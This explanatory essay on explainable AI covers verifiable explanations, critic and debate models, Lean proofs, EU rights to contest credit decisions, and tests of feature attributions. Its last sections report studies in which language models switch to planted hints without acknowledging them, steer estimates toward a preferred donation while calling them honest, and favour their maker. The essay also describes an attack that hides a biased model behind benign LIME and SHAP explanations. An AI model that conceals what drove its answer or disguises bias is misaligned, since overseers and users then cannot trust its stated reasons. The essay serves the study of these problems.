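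A reliabilist can reply that a feature attribution doesn't show whether this applicant will default either. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) also distinguish the reliability of a process from the correctness of any one result. But they accept that past performance doesn't show whether a person should rely on the AI in the case at hand, and that a good average can hide failures in a subgroup. They treat the record of a person and an AI working together as one indicator among several. Another is how stable performance is when the system changes.

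That defence works better for a general policy than for exceptions to it. A good record can justify following the model on routine applications, but the officer may have a reason to depart from it here, because the model's inputs don't include the new job. Level 1 on Shen's ladder is enough for her to see this.

Distribution shift is a harder problem. On Durán's account, an algorithm is reliable only over an appropriate range of cases, so if a recession changes who repays, the algorithm may stop being reliable and its predictions may no longer be justified. This keeps the theory consistent but doesn't help the officer, who can't see the change on the screen. Monitoring will eventually reveal it, but only after some borrowers have defaulted. An explanation can sometimes give earlier warning. For example, anyone who knew that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers could have predicted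 that it would struggle with web pages, which don't have them.

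## Letting the person check or contest the answer

A loan officer can check some answers without knowing how the program works or how often it makes mistakes. For example, if the program extracts an income of £40,000 from a payslip and highlights the line it used, she can look at that line.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the recommendation. Its main example is a maze, where an AI answers whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only the word "yes" has to believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws a route, the person can quickly trace it to confirm the answer. A route that runs through a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, because another route may work, so the person would then have to solve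 the maze.

The check has to cost less than working out the answer. Suppose solving a maze takes time s, tracing a route takes time v, and the AI's route is right with probability a. Checking first, and solving the maze only when the check fails, takes on average

v + (1 − a) × s

which is less than s whenever v < a × s. If a maze takes 60 seconds to solve and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking saves time as long as it takes less than 48 seconds.

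A risk score listed with its top features doesn't let a loan officer check whether the prediction is right. She learns that debt ratio added 0.125 to the score and income added 0.075, but not whether this applicant will repay. The prediction can be right or wrong regardless of how sensible its reasons are, so even if she spots foolish reasons, she still has to assess the application from scratch.

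Highlighting part of a text can help a person check an AI's answers to some questions but not others. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but they make the wrong answer look right.

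Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's computation less important, for a single decision, than whether it lets a person verify the answer. For example, a route through a maze works no matter how the AI found it. Weld's emphasis was different in 2018, when he and Bansal proposed in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* that users be able to question an explanation until they were satisfied that they understood the system.

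Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer and whether the experiment found synergy, meaning that the person and AI together did better than either alone.

| | Synergy | Unclear | No synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation doesn't allow it | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, people who saw the AI's explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only its recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. The five successes also involved tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, while most of the failures involved tasks such as judging loans and predicting reoffending. Their claim that explanations are useful only to the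 extent that they let a person verify the answer may also be too strong, because in decision theory, information can improve a choice without settling which answer is right.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if a person can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of pictures correctly but whose explanations always reveal whether a label is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone can accept the correct labels and label the other pictures themselves, which raises their expected accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. A person who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

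### Evidence for and against each option

Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest to the start. Drawing a route to the recommended exit doesn't show that the answer is correct, because another exit may be closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, although the person would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

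Tim Miller proposed a similar change for decisions in general in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). In his approach, called evaluative AI, the software doesn't have to recommend anything. The person considers a possible answer, and the software supplies evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspects a particular diagnosis can test it before a software recommendation influences her. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best when an organisation has to make a large number of decisions.

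One way to measure the evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a fact is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight = log [ P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | not hypothesis) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the loan example, knowing the income raises the probability of repayment from 0.50 to 0.60, so the odds rise from 1 to 1.5 and the weight is log 1.5, or 0.41. Adding the debt ratio raises the odds to 2.33 and has a weight of 0.44. Suppose the lender also found that, at any given income and debt ratio, recent job changes were half as common among people who repaid as among people who defaulted. A job change would then have a weight of −0.69 and lower the probability of repayment to 0.54, and the officer would see two facts in favour of repayment and one against it.

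Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach in experiments with people, comparing it with a design that gave recommendations and one that gave only an explanation. People who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than people using either alternative, and relied less on the AI. But they were slightly more likely than people who saw recommendations to go against the AI when it was right.

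*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents evidence for and against several cancer diagnoses from photographs of skin. A doctor may notice that the evidence conflicts with something she can see, but she can't confirm a diagnosis by reading the weights the model gives the evidence. The model also computes both sides of the evidence, so an error in the model can distort both. According to Fok and Weld, this kind of support also takes more time and effort than a recommendation.

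### Critics and debates

A person can also use a critic model, which reads another model's answer and describes possible errors. For example, a reviewer who can't tell whether a whole program works may be able to check the critic's claim that line 40 fails when a list is empty. However, the program isn't necessarily correct if the critic finds no errors.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critic models at OpenAI to find problems in code that language models had written. On naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the models' criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

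In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. A judge who doesn't know the answer may still be able to tell which side's claims hold up against the other's objections. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

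The marked quotations gave judges something to verify, like the route through the maze. A person judging a loan forecast would have no such text to check. The comparison also favored debate, because judges who saw no debate knew nothing about the story. Results elsewhere are mixed. In Fok and Weld's table, one experiment with written arguments about long documents showed no synergy, while two that let people interact with a model did.

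### What a formal proof leaves to trust

Formal proof allows the most thorough checking. A mathematician writes a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, people can rely on it without understanding it or trusting its author, even if the author is a language model that is badly overconfident about its abilities.

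In their study of 100 conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues produced about 13,000 lines of Lean for thirteen problems, including the nine they counted as solved. The files contain no skipped steps and use only the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library. Khaitan and colleagues explain in an appendix what a reader still has to check.

The formal statement may not say what people meant. One conjecture concerned curved surfaces that satisfy an equation with an adjustable number a. It held that, for any a outside a certain range, every complete surface of this kind has a simple quadratic formula. The equation involves the second derivatives of

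w = (det D²f)^a

where f is the surface's formula and D²f is the table of its second derivatives. If a is 0, w equals 1 everywhere, its derivatives are all 0, and every surface satisfies the equation. The model could therefore refute the statement with f = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴, which isn't quadratic. The proof is correct, but it reveals nothing about the values of a that the mathematicians had in mind. In another problem, the written version left out a technical condition, and the model found a counterexample that violated it. Khaitan and colleagues counted neither problem as solved.

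To catch differences between the Lean and the written problem, they had one model translate each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical language and another compare the result with the source. The check caught two errors in an earlier draft, one of which would have left a theorem with a condition that nothing could satisfy. All thirteen final versions passed, including the two that answered the wrong question, because comparing a statement with the written problem can't reveal a mistake in the problem itself.

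A proof can also depend on facts that the kernel hasn't checked. Lean's library lacks much of the geometry that these conjectures involve, so several files include geometric results as named assumptions. For those files, the kernel has confirmed only that the conclusion follows if the assumptions hold. Many are established theorems that nobody has yet written in Lean, but a reader has to confirm that they are true and stated correctly. Khaitan and colleagues describe four of the thirteen results as essentially free of such assumptions, and none of those four is among the nine they counted.

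Some results are easy to check without Lean. Another conjecture held that a certain weighted surface area is below 2 for every convex shape, in any number of dimensions. The model offered a nine-dimensional cube whose weighted area is

18 × e^(−1.44) × erf(1.2)⁸ ≈ 2.01

where erf is a standard function found in most mathematical software. Someone who accepts the formula for a cube's area needs only a few seconds to see that the conjecture is false.

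### What a refused applicant needs

The applicant can check things that the officer can't. Suppose the £12,000 of debt on file includes a £2,400 loan that the applicant has already repaid. The true debt ratio is then 24% instead of 30%. In the earlier counterfactual example, that change raises the score from 0.70 to 0.75, which is enough for approval. The applicant could find this mistake by seeing the debt figure, but not by learning that the debt ratio added 0.125 to the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the point that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

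An applicant can also dispute an accurate prediction, for instance because the lender used information it had no right to use. To support such a dispute, an explanation has to cover the decision as well as the model. EU law already requires something similar of online platforms. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a hosting service that restricts someone's content must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means and how the person can seek redress. A lender could give a refused applicant the same information, along with the threshold and the figures on file.

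*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes critics who think a right to such explanations demands far more transparency than people expect of service industries, public policy or even science. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that if an organisation can't give people enough information to contest a decision, it may be wrong to automate that decision.

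The EU's highest court ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court had to enforce that finding and asked the EU court what the company had to provide.

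According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, and is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The requirement to describe what was "actually applied" also seems to count against a post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model.

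The GDPR's right to contest a decision covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help an applicant whose file a loan officer really reviewed. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

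The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The amending law of July 2026 kept that date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its wording it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and without those rules it is hard to say which systems the right covers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the right takes effect in practice.

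Even then, many applicants may have to wait, because most high-risk systems that were in use before the high-risk rules took effect fall under the amended Act only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that keeps its old model might owe no explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply.

Letting people contest decisions also finds only some mistakes, because people who are given a loan by mistake usually have no reason to complain, unlike those who are refused one.

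### Predictions about the future

Nobody can check a forecast of repayment, reoffending or relapse when the decision is due, because the event hasn't happened yet. A loan applicant's payslip, for example, doesn't show whether they will still have a job in two years. Fok and Weld accept this limit, which rules out checking for many of the decisions where people most want help.

The officer can still check what the forecast depends on, because the income and debts on the form and the model's lack of any information about employment are all facts about the present. Rudin's calculation about mistyped COMPAS forms suggests that such checks can matter a great deal.

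A prediction can still be wrong when every input is correct. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same prediction, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, a loan officer should have trusted the model in one case and not in the other, though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld propose judging her strategy rather than the outcome. She relies appropriately if she follows the model whenever she should expect it to do better than she would, even if its prediction turns out to be wrong.

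To apply that standard, the officer again needs records and calibration, since past cases are the main evidence of whether she or the algorithm is more likely to be right. But she can combine them with what she knows about the current case. Fok and Weld compare this with a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can go wrong in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers recognise such a scene and set the exposure themselves. Similarly, the officer could treat the applicant's recent job change as a sign that the prediction may be wrong and judge the case herself.

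## Are feature attributions true to the model?

A loan officer can check the income on a form against a payslip, but she has nothing to check a feature attribution against. SHAP's figures for income and debt ratio look sensible, but they would look just as sensible if the model had worked in some other way. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately describes the model's computation. Defenders of attributions point to cases like the husky classifier, where LIME revealed a reliance on snow that researchers had deliberately trained into the model. Critics reply that an attribution can look right and still be wrong, and they have built tests to detect such errors.

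### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attributions that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erases what the network has learned, so a faithful map of its reasons for answering "bird" should change a great deal.

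Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed the test because their maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. In a second check, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, so they could only memorise the training pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model. A viewer may well find a map that outlines a bird convincing, because a person would look there too.

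Another method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Each pixel gets a value whose sign shows whether it counted for or against the answer. When the model had random weights, the method's maps still showed the bird's outline, but the signs no longer matched those in the original maps.

Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, do give different attributions when the weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the checks. In its test on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing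 is weak evidence, though, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent the model.

### Methods that disagree with each other

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. They worried when two methods chose different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

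To measure the first kind of disagreement, the researchers used the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If SHAP and LIME share three of their top five features, their agreement is 0.6. Researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across several kinds of model. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

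Disagreement between attribution methods proves that at least one is wrong only if they measure the same thing, and their defenders say they don't. But picking a favourite method doesn't tell a data scientist what it measures.

### Hidden biases and unknown cues

LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of an application, many of which combine facts that no real applicant would have. A dishonest lender could exploit this by building a model that discriminates on realistic applications but uses only harmless features on the unrealistic ones. The explanation would then mostly describe the harmless behaviour. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), which Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, summarises as showing that an adversary can hide a biased model behind benign-looking explanations. An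 auditor therefore can't clear a suspect lender using LIME or SHAP alone, though the result doesn't show that honest models often mislead in this way.

Even without an adversary, people may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in pictures. They added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, so that a model could learn to estimate age from the tag. They also tried stripes and a blurred background.

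When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at pictures containing it, the attributions highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a map showing only the tag. But maps for a sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer could easily wrongly conclude that the sound model relied on the tag. The methods worked poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

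The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned some participants about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
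| TCAV, which tests for concepts the user names | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no group clearly rejected the cue-reliant model, and that with a warning, only the TCAV group did. That seems to slightly understate the explanations' effect. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the cue-reliant model a point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two equally. Still, a median rating of 3 probably wouldn't stop anyone from releasing the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may help detect unknown cues.

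### What a correct attribution can't reveal

The tests so far ask whether attributions respond to the model and whether people can use them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what anyone can infer from an attribution even if the program has calculated it correctly. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data. The paper calls this completeness.
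- If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. The paper calls this linearity.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size are.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two. Now suppose a user wants to distinguish between two ways the model might behave near a particular case, such as a score that rises with the debt ratio and one that falls. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

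specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule reports a rising score when the score rises, and specificity is the probability that it doesn't report a rise when the score falls. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and the theorem means that no rule can guarantee a better combination of the two than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose that applicants have debt ratios of 20%, 30% or 40%, in equal numbers, and that two models give them these scores:

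| Debt ratio | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Both models have an average score of 0.50 and give 0.70 to an applicant with a debt ratio of 30%. Debt ratio is the only feature, so completeness requires SHAP to attribute the whole difference of 0.20 to it in both cases. If the lender approves scores of 0.75 and above, paying off debts until the ratio is 20% would get the loan approved under the first model but hurt the application under the second. The attribution is correct for both models, but the applicant's adviser can't use it to determine which one the lender has.

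The general proof uses the same idea. Changing a model's predictions for inputs far from the applicant shifts the average, and so the attribution, without affecting how the model behaves nearby. So for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both.

No sensible lender would use the second model, so it matters how often ordinary models cause this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues first showed that the attribution would have the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of a family of simple curves. They then trained neural networks on five datasets of tables and three of pictures. They tested whether attributions revealed if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes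 did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the pictures. The picture test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few people use a saliency map to ask about a single pixel.

Their alternative is to ask the model directly. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature, n random queries within a distance δ will detect an effect of at least ε with probability

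1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply if several features can change together, to about 20,000 queries for ten features. That is still less than SHAP can use. With the settings in Patel's experiment, SHAP evaluated the model 60,000 times for each explanation. The counterfactual search that Wachter and colleagues proposed also queries the model directly, so it would have found the difference between the two loan models.

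### Ranking correlated features

Many people use attributions to rank features over a whole dataset, usually by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such a ranking can't have all of three properties when features are correlated:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger average attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher.
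- Stable: the ranking stays the same when the developers retrain the model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness in the previous theorem.

The proof needs two models whose attributions rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose the lender trains its model twice, and income has the larger average attribution the first time and debt ratio the second. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say income. A stable ranking must then put income higher for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put debt ratio higher, which is a contradiction.

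This holds for any attribution method, and the authors checked it in Lean. Its practical importance depends on how often retraining produces two such models. If two features carry much the same information, a model can rely on either and predict equally well, so the Rashomon set contains models that rank them in opposite orders. When the two features are exactly interchangeable, each order is equally likely.

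Correlation alone isn't enough to make two features change order in importance when a model is retrained. In a set of 32,581 real loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features, one with a correlation of 0.86, and no pair changed order. In each pair, one feature was clearly more important than the other.

To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. The models were boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair of features was in the minority order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 93% for datasets with 20 or more features and 35% for those with fewer.

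The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, not the share of rankings that are unreliable. The paper calls the figure conservative because 20 models may be too few to reveal an unstable pair. But it gives the chance of detecting one as 32% in one place and 60% in another. A dataset with hundreds of pairs also has many chances to exceed the 10% threshold by luck, which could make the figure too high.

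Their remedy is to train many models, average the attributions and report a tie where two features can't be separated. To put two features in the right order 95% of the time, the number of models should be at least

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between their average attributions and σ is how much that gap varies between retrained models. If the gap is half the variation, 11 models are enough. For the least stable pair in a well-known breast cancer dataset, the gap is only about 0.15 of the variation, which calls for about 120. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. The paper's summary promises less than 1% with 25 models, which its own results don't support.

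Under the theorem, a lender's ranking can still be both faithful and complete if the lender keeps the same model, and anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same result, apart from sampling error. But retraining can also change the explanations of single cases. In a simulation with 25 loan models and five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given to 43% of refused applicants would have depended on which model the lender used.

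Averaging over 25 models may not help those applicants. The average describes what such models tend to rely on, but the lender used only one of them to refuse the loan. To comply with the EU court's ruling on credit assessments, the lender needs to explain the model it used, even if the explanation would be different for next year's model.

### Changing the kind of model or the encoding

Changing the kind of model can also change the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP explanations from models that gave the same answers, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Explanations from models of the same kind mostly agreed, but those from tree-based and linear models often differed. In the paper's example, one model attributes a defendant's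 high risk score mainly to prior convictions and another mainly to age.

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its difference from its average, whatever values the other features take. In a tree-based model, the effect of income can depend on the debt ratio, and SHAP then divides that joint effect between the two features.

But the models that "gave the same answers" only assigned each person to the same class. One loan model might score an applicant 0.76 and another 0.95, and both would approve the loan. The models are different functions, so faithful explanations of them should differ. The result is therefore poor evidence that SHAP misdescribes models. It is better evidence against treating an attribution as a fact about the applicant, since the lender could have chosen another model and given a different reason for the same decision.

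Patel's experiment raises a similar issue about how developers encode a feature. Patel trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, froze it, and then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using six versions of the bands. LIME and SHAP vary a little from run to run, so Patel measured that variation first. SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than the run-to-run variation in all six versions, and LIME's did in two. Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age without any change in the predicted class, although the ranking of features hardly changed.

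Patel also proves that, for SHAP, using bands in this way is the same as giving the original model the rounded ages. With three bands of equal width, the model treats everyone under about 41 as 29, so we would expect age's contribution to change for a 40-year-old. Again the explanation changed because the computation did, and a reader who sees only "age: 0.08" can't tell which age the model received.

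### Whether the methods answer different questions

Sarpong and Commey defend attributions by arguing that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct. Every method depends on choices, such as what replaces an absent feature, what the case is compared with and which altered copies of the case count as nearby. Methods based on different choices measure different things. They propose that anyone who publishes attributions complete a ten-item checklist, so that readers can see which assumptions produced the figures.

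Elangovan and Ting (2026) set a stricter standard in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three image models on chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped before and after further training. An overlap of 1 would mean that the highlighted areas had not moved.

| Model | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
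|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Which model's explanations are most stable depends on the attribution method, though ResNet50V2 is least stable with either method. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to test several methods before claiming that a model's explanations are stable, or to limit the claim to the method they used.

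One can test the defenders' reply by giving two methods the same choices and checking whether they still disagree. In the loan example, LIME and SHAP gave slightly different figures, but the difference disappears if LIME uses SHAP's weights. If two methods still disagree when their choices match, at least one program's estimate is inaccurate.

This defence fails for a method whose output doesn't depend on the model's weights, because the answer to any question about a trained model changes when those weights are randomised. It is also little help to an applicant with a specific question, such as whether paying off a debt would improve their chances. That question has a correct answer, and Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP isn't guaranteed to give it.

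More direct tests could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would take the kinds of model that lenders and hospitals use and choose a question in advance, such as whether a score would rise if the debt ratio fell by five points. They could find the true answer by querying the model, or plant a cue and tell nobody. They would then count how often attributions led people to the right answer and how often they raised a false alarm, and check whether the same number of direct queries would have done better. If attributions did well, the impossible cases in the theorem would matter mainly when someone is trying to deceive an auditor. If they did no better than on Bilodeau and colleagues' networks, a lender with a question about its model should query it directly.

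## Are a language model's stated reasons true to how it reached its answer?

A language model can write its own explanation, without a separate program such as LIME or SHAP. Suppose the loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot, along with a colleague's note recommending refusal. The chatbot also recommends refusal and gives the debt ratio as its reason. That may be a sensible reason, but it may not be what produced the recommendation, since the chatbot might have recommended approval without the note.

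A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer, working through the problem step by step. A self-explanation is an account it writes afterwards, when someone asks how it got the answer. Many researchers assume that a chain of thought is a true account of the model's computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought. It classified 217 as having central claims that depend on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

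### Why some reasoning has to appear in the text

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, making one pass through its layers for each. Results from the last layers can return to the first layers only as written text, which the model reads on its next pass. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument but adds that other relevant reasoning may never appear in the text.

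A model can copy a recommendation from a colleague's note in very few steps, so the copying fits into a single pass and the model doesn't have to write it down. An explanation the model gives after answering is even less constrained, because the answer already exists.

### Planting a hint

To test stated reasons, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch. They then check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

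acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and instead argued for the wrong answers. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on chain of thought (CoT), accepts that this refutes the simplest picture, in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

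Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint on general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

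Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and hints in words produced 10,276 switched answers. A language model acting as judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't consistently better. The kind of hint mattered too:

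| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. The choice of judge can greatly affect the score. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68% with the main judge and 99% with a second method that combined keywords with a panel of three models. These percentages therefore depend too much on the test to be treated as fixed properties of a model.

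### Influences without a planted answer

Newer models follow planted hints less often, so there are fewer switched answers to examine. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what they call a model's values, such as a preference for good causes or for the company that made it. They asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers swapped the two causes to see whether the donation affected the estimate.

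In one run, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave a figure below 40 million. Its estimates fell from 54 million to 48 million, then to 41 million, and it settled on 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. The falling estimates might make a reader suspicious, but not if they believed the summary. A Qwen model, by contrast, wrote that it should aim for a number on the good side.

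In another question, closer to ordinary use, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias on this question.

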